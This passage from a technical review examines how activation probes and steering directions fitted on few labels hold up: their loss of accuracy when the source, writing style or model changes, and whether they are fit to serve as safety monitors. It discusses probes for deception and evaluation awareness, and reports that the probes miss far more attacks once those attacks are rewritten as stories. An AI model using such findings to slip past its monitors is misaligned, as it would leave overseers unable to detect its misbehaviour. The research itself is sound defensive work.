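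The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to linear probes. The researchers tuned their training settings for larger probes, and on a range of other tasks their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. Dilution would still weaken a better linear probe.

The size of the loss depends on what changes. Mishra and colleagues separated three kinds of change for the medical probes described earlier, which had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook-style statements:

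- **Specialty.** Testing on medical specialties absent from the training set lowered AUROC by 0.03.
- **Writing style.** Rewriting the statements as clinical notes, patient questions or casual messages lowered it by about 0.10.
- **Source.** Moving to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, where the probes were close to chance.

They rewrote 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56. By elimination, they attribute the failure to how that exam's questions were constructed, most plausibly to its wrong answers. An operator couldn't have predicted this from how closely the text resembled the training data. Real patient questions look even less like that data, yet the probes on the two larger models scored 0.68 and 0.70 on them.

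Spreading the same number of labels over all four writing styles raised AUROC by 0.06 on the three styles absent from the original probe's training data, and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook style. As with Checkervarty's instruction probes, varied examples helped more than additional examples of a familiar kind.

### Cut-offs that don't carry over

Even if a probe still ranks statements well after a change of source, its cut-off may no longer work. For one model that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cut-off varied between 0.04 and 1.00 across the four writing styles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw scores were also poor estimates of probability. Their average calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a probe gives and the share of correct answers among statements with similar scores, was 0.34. Refitting the scale with a simple logistic curve on about 100 labelled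 statements reduced the error to 0.14. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, reduced it only to 0.23, probably because it overfitted.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied a cut-off chosen on one dataset to several others. Their probes used the difference of means to distinguish test prompts from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They chose the cut-off that maximised Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The probe they used for most of their analysis had an AUROC of 0.82, and its accuracy varied considerably between datasets. It classified 100% of the prompts in one deception test as tests, but only 37% in another. Because the cut-off came from a different dataset, it is hard to know whether the model represented the second set of prompts as more realistic or whether all the scores for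 that set had shifted.

Youden's J is also a poor choice for rare events, because it gives a one-point rise in recall the same weight as a one-point fall in the false-alarm rate. In the bell-curve model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.82 has a recall of about 74% and a false-alarm rate of 26% at the cut-off that maximises J. In the earlier example, that means 74 hits and about 260,000 false alarms per million conversations.

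### Scripted positives

Because the monitored model rarely misbehaves on its own, researchers often get positive examples by instructing a model to lie or by collecting text that another model or a person wrote. A probe fitted on such examples may learn to detect acting or another writer's style instead of the misbehaviour.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers showed in 2025 that probes can detect deception reliably across diverse datasets. But in three of the four deception datasets that Nguyen and colleagues examined, their probe classified between 81% and 100% of the prompts as tests. In some of the datasets, scripted conversations in which the assistant deceived somebody also tended to look more test-like than honest ones. They say this needs more investigation. If it holds up, a deception probe could score well on such data by detecting artificial situations,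 and it would then miss deception in ordinary use.

The medical probes have a similar limitation. Exam authors wrote the wrong answers in their data, and a language model then rephrased them. Mishra and colleagues point out that nobody knows how these answers relate to the errors a deployed model produces on its own.

Scripted positives are still useful for fitting a probe when there is nothing else. Even ten real cases from the monitored model are worth having for testing. If a probe with 90% recall on scripted deception catches only two of ten real cases, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

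### When an update makes the probe stale

Operators also change the model after fitting a probe, for example by quantizing it (storing its weights with less precision to save memory) or fine-tuning it for a new purpose. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes on two open models, applied 12 kinds of update to the models and measured how the unchanged probes performed. The probes monitored for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse.

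Quantization lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model, did so in 54%. In about 14% of the fine-tuning cases, the probe's AUROC was below 0.70 afterwards.

The damage varied greatly with the concept. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for personal information, but in only 8% for refusal. Training a model to change how it refuses didn't necessarily break the refusal probe, so an operator can't tell from an update's topic alone whether a probe still works.

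For the high-stakes probes, a small loss of AUROC again came with a larger loss of recall. The median AUROC fell by 0.014, while the median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.12. The bell-curve formula predicts a fall in recall of about 0.13. The individual recall figures are rough because even the larger test sets had only about 150 negatives, so a 1% false-alarm rate means only one or two false alarms.

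Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but along a different direction. Duan also found that realigning the updated model's activations, which needs no labels, restored the probe in all 111 cases that needed repair in a targeted test. The evidence covers two fairly small models and probes with up to about 600 training examples each, so probes fitted on tens of labels might degrade faster or slower.

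Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fit the probe on the angles between each text's activations and those of 300 or 600 fixed anchor texts, instead of on the activations themselves. To use the probe on a new model, the operator only has to run the anchor texts through that model, without labelling anything. Probes moved to a different model kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, and after updates to a single model they kept more of their performance than ordinary probes did. Some transferred less well. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.89 on the original model to about 0.73 on other models.

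With either method, the operator still has to test the probe after fine-tuning. If the label describes the user's message, the operator can reuse the old test set by running the same labelled messages through the updated model. If the label describes the model's own behaviour, someone has to label the updated model's replies, because it may behave differently.

### Deploying a probe fitted on tens of labels

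A probe fitted on few labels is most worth deploying when reviewers can read only a fixed number of conversations. Suppose they can read 1,000 out of a million, of which 100 are positive. A random sample of 1,000 would contain a positive about one time in ten. By the bell-curve formula, the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations would contain about 14 positives if the probe's AUROC is 0.92, and about 3 if it is 0.80. In Checkervarty's study, high-stakes probes reached roughly 0.92 with 80 to 170 generated examples. Reviewers start at the top of the list, so no cut-off has to carry over from another dataset, and the cases they find become new labels. Those labels will over-represent the kinds of case the probe already recognises, so reviewers should spend part of their time on random conversations or other sources of positives.

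The argument against trusting such a probe is that it will miss most rare positives, and its operator won't know how many. If five real cases occur in a month and the recall is 14%, the probe will miss all five about 47% of the time. An operator who treats a month without alarms as evidence of safety could be worse off than one with no monitor. The probe misses even more when people try to evade it. In the Gemini tests, the preferred probe missed 9% of plain short attacks but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

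On balance, tens of labels can justify using a probe to choose what a person or a stronger monitor reviews first, provided that the labels cover the main kinds of traffic. The operator should set the cut-off on recent unlabelled traffic and retest the probe each time the model is fine-tuned. Cross-validation lets the operator use every positive for both fitting and testing, so with 30 positives, a recall of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Automatic blocking is much harder to justify because it requires thousands of negatives to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough, and dozens of real positives from each important kind of traffic to show that recall is high enough.

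## When a direction fitted on few labels can be trusted for steering

Steering changes the activations from which the model computes its next words, so errors in the direction affect the text it generates. A poor direction used for monitoring only causes missed cases and false alarms, because monitoring doesn't change the activations.

### Adding a direction while the model writes

To steer, the operator replaces each activation a at one layer with

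a + λs,

where s is the fitted direction at its original length and λ is the steering strength. The change applies at every token, and all later layers compute from the changed activations. If s is the difference of means for politeness, λ = 1 moves the average rude activation onto the average polite one.

The estimate s is the true difference δ plus a sampling error. On average the error has no component along δ, so λ = 1 gives the full intended movement on average, even with few labels. The error also adds a push in an unrelated direction, about √(ρ/n) times as long as δ for n pairs. When the noise ratio ρ is 24, this push is about 1.5 times as long as δ with ten pairs and 0.4 times as long with 150.

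The harm from this push depends on how large it is compared with the normal variation in activations. With n unpaired examples per class, the error is about √(2/n) times as long as a typical activation's deviation from its class average. For ten examples per class and λ = 1, the push is 0.45 times that deviation, which is well within ordinary variation. At λ = 5 it is 2.2 times the deviation, and it is the same at every token. A rough direction may therefore work for gentle steering but damage the text sooner than a more accurate one as λ rises.

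Even an exact direction may fail to steer, because later layers might not turn a movement along it into different words.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

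For the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions were used to choose the strength and the other five to score it. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

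The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, trained like logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

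The top three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing autoencoder features by AUROC greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. The gap between the difference of means and the linear probe is expected, given the earlier distinction between describing a concept and reading it.

ReFT-r1 also fits a single direction, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the positive examples when the direction is added. With the same 144 examples, it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Changing the training objective may therefore help steering more than collecting more labels.

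The training data may have disadvantaged the difference of means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so each direction may partly reflect the difference between their writing styles. The detection test also seems to have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

Later work has changed how autoencoders rank for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. Most features do only one of these. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoder's steering score on Gemma-2-9B.

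Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered nearly as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench but less well than prompting. The result applies to concepts that already have a good feature, so it is weaker evidence about a concept chosen in advance.

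Prompting no longer outperforms steering in every test. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation changes to imitate the effect of a prompt, and this method scored higher than prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models. On the smaller model, however, the steered answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

### Agreement between pairs and reversed effects

AxBench measures average success over many concepts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. The paper is a short account of the research in Braun's thesis and uses the same 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers measured the score (logit) the model gives the answer showing the behaviour, minus the score it gives the other answer. If adding the direction lowered this difference,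 they counted the question as reversed.

Steering raised the difference on average for all seven prompt types, but it lowered the difference on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type. On the six datasets easiest to steer, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions went the wrong way. On the six hardest, about half did, as one would expect from a direction unrelated to the behaviour. These percentages include tiny reversals as well as large ones, and many of the reversals may not have changed the model's answer.

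Two properties of the training activations predicted both larger effects and fewer reversals:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the activation difference for one pair and the direction fitted on all pairs.
- **Separation** is d′ along the difference of means.

Directional agreement is roughly the cosine between a direction fitted on a single pair and the true direction, so it falls as the noise ratio rises. Behaviours whose directions stabilise with few labels should therefore also be easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* confirms this, finding that directions for the more steerable datasets stabilised with fewer pairs.

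More labels would probably not make steering work for the hard behaviours. Each direction came from 250 pairs, so even at a ρ of 24 its cosine with the true direction would be about 0.96. That is too close for sampling noise to explain why steering had the reverse effect on half the questions. A more likely reason, which Braun and colleagues also suggest, is that no single direction represents the behaviour well.

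The results across prompt types support this. The directions from different prompt types differed a lot, but datasets that were easy to steer with one type were mostly easy to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions matched less well, and for some pairs of prompt types they were negatively correlated. It would be worth testing whether averaging the directions reduces the reversals, since different directions may fail on different questions.

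A researcher with few labels has to measure separation on examples that she didn't use for fitting. In the earlier case with a noise ratio of 512 and a true separation of 4, a direction fitted on ten labels per class would show a separation of about 29 on its own training messages, but about 0.55 on new ones. The thesis reports that the classes separate fully along discriminant and logistic regression directions, even for a behaviour that is hard to steer. But this result comes from the 1,000 activations used for fitting, so it isn't evidence that the directions would separate new ones.

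### Why another study found no link with separation

Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion about separation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated the output from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait score was −0.045. With 50 data points, the 95% interval is roughly −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong correlation.

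The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested six newer models on 38 datasets and found a correlation of 0.76 between steering success and a signal-to-noise ratio roughly equal to 1/ρ. The correlation was 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models.

The measures of separation differ much more. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as the difference between average activations and in another as the difference in trait scores between positive and negative examples. Unlike d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio, neither version divides by the spread within each class. A large difference between averages can come from noisy activations, so it is a poor guide to how consistently the examples differ.

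The measures of success differ too. Bas and Novak used the trait score of the steered text, not the gain over unsteered text, so a model that is already agreeable would score high with almost any direction. Braun and colleagues, like *Signatures of Steerability*, measured how steering changed the scores of two given answers. This shows little about whether the model can write good text in the desired style.

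Part of the correlation in *Signatures of Steerability* may also come from differences in the directions' lengths, which the paper doesn't rescale to a common value. It measures success by how fast the answer scores change as λ increases. A longer difference of means pushes the model further for the same λ, and it also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. The reversal rates are better evidence, because lengthening a direction doesn't by itself make a backwards effect go the right way.

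The choice of behaviours probably matters as well. Personality traits averaged 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with a prompt. For public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for the prompt. Examples of Marie Curie's voice can produce a clear direction, but adding that direction can't supply biographical facts that the model isn't already using. Braun's two-choice questions don't require such knowledge.

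On balance, differences in the measures explain most of the disagreement, and differences in the behaviours explain some of it. Computing both the noise ratio and the gain over unsteered text for the same 50 behaviours would test this directly. Until then, a high noise ratio is a good warning sign, but a low one doesn't guarantee good open-ended text. For autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) offers a predictor that needs no labels. It found that features whose directions lie close to those of other features tend to be harder to steer with, but the strongest correlation was only −0.49.

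Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples. Directions from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets allowed stronger steering and gave better results. Sampling error would produce this pattern, because at a given λ, extra examples shorten the unrelated push without changing the average movement along δ. If that push alone limited the strength, four times as many labels would allow twice the λ.

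The evidence for this is thin because the published curves cover only one persona, "vegan". The examples were also not fully independent. The standard set for a behaviour had 200 examples, made by combining each of five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions, so noise from the wording of the prompts averages out over only five prompts on each side.

### Removing a direction

Adding a direction and observing the behaviour is a sufficiency test, which shows that the push is enough to change what the model does. A necessity test removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour stops. With w as the direction at unit length, each activation a becomes

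a − (a·w)w,

which sets its score along w to zero.

The two tests can disagree, because a large enough shift along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In Gemma-2, subtracting a multiple of a refusal direction fitted by difference of means made refusals rarer, but removing the direction altogether raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. A refusal direction fitted by logistic regression did pass the necessity test in that model. The methods' results were reversed for sycophancy in Llama-3, where removing the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy and removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect.

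The failure in Gemma-2 may have occurred because the difference of means also contained a correlated feature such as formality or length. Refitting after removing the largest principal component of the within-class variation gave a direction whose cosine similarity with the original was only 0.54. Removing this new direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points.

This suggests keeping the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and using the refitted one otherwise. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and training stage, this rule selected a working direction in all 17 where one existed. However, the threshold comes from those same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviours in four model families. Any threshold between about 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same choices, so 0.80 still needs testing on other behaviours.

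Necessity tests also require a more accurate direction than steering does. If w has a cosine of c with the true direction, removing w leaves a share 1 − c² of the class difference along the true direction. This share equals ρ/(n + ρ), where ρ is the noise ratio. The table gives the results for ρ = 24.

| Pairs | Cosine with the true direction | Unrelated push at λ = 1, relative to δ | Class difference left after removal |
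|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 71% |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 32% |
| 150 | 0.93 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 5% |

Removing a direction fitted on ten pairs leaves most of the difference between the two classes in place, so a failed necessity test wouldn't show that the model ignores the concept. A failed test is informative only once the direction is stable, and even then, later layers may rebuild the removed information from other parts of the activation.

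If the goal is only to make text politer, it is enough for the direction to pass a sufficiency test without much damage. A necessity test matters when the goal is to show that the model uses the direction, or to suppress a behaviour by removing the direction.

### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

If sampling noise limits steering, filtering it out could substitute for some labels. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried this in four steps:

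1. Run the labelled activations through a sparse autoencoder.
2. Keep the k features whose average values differ most between the positive and negative examples, and set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the activations from the remaining features, adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the first place.
4. Fit the difference of means or a linear probe on the result.

The experiments covered six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct. The autoencoder had 131,072 features, and k ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. The success rate was the increase in the share of 50 test prompts that produced the desired behaviour.

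For the difference of means, the best k for each concept raised the success rate in five of the six. The rate for sycophancy, for example, rose from 16% to 26%. But choosing the best of four settings afterwards favours the new method, and ten percentage points are only five prompts. Averaging the published rates over the six concepts at each fixed k gives a less flattering picture:

| Fitting method | No denoising | k = 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
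|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

With denoising, the difference of means improved by 2 to 4 points at three of the four settings, but the linear probe got worse at all four. These results don't support denoising as a general remedy, though it may help the difference of means a little.

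Zhao and colleagues also amplified the features their filter discards before fitting the direction, and steering generally became less successful. This is better evidence that noise in the direction harms steering than that the filter removes the noise.

The filter is likely to be least reliable with very few labels, when accidental differences make it hard to pick the right features and it would keep some of the noise it should remove. A researcher who has an autoencoder can compare the agreement between halves with and without the filter, as long as she selects the features separately in each half.

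### Testing a direction from few labels

The politeness researcher can test a direction fitted on ten or twenty pairs without labelling many more messages, because the test mostly involves generating text and rating it. She should fix the layer beforehand and use prompts that weren't used to fit the direction. She can use half of these prompts to choose λ and the other half to measure the result, as in AxBench.

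1. **Agreement between halves.** She runs the split-half procedure on her pairs. If the halves agree no better than with shuffled labels, she needs more pairs before any steering result can be attributed to the concept.
2. **Dose response.** She generates replies at several values of λ, including zero and negative ones. Politeness should rise with λ over some range and fall when λ is negative. In Bas and Novak's tests, trait scores usually peaked at low or moderate strengths and then declined, so testing a single large λ could make a useful direction look useless.
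3. **Random directions of equal length.** She shuffles the labels, refits, rescales each result to the length of the real direction, and steers with it at the same λ. Shuffled labels are a fairer comparison than completely random vectors, because the directions they produce have the same kind of noise as the real one. If the real direction increases politeness more than all of 19 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.
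4. **Reversals on individual prompts.** She counts the prompts whose replies became ruder. With 50 prompts, a reversal rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from the 50% expected by chance. Since sampled text varies from one reply to the next, she should average several replies per prompt, both with and without steering.
5. **Side effects on text quality.** She rates whether the replies are still coherent and still answer the question, and includes prompts for which politeness hardly matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides a broader evaluation suite for this purpose.

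A promising direction is most likely to fail the last test. In AxBench, raising the steering strength made every steering method worse at following instructions. In Bas and Novak's tests, steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted replies scored around 80 and 88. Those averages probably include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so the fairest comparison is how much each method increases politeness for the same loss of quality.

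She should also compare the direction with a plain instruction to be polite. If the instruction gives the same gain in politeness with less damage, there is little reason to steer with the direction, however stable it is.
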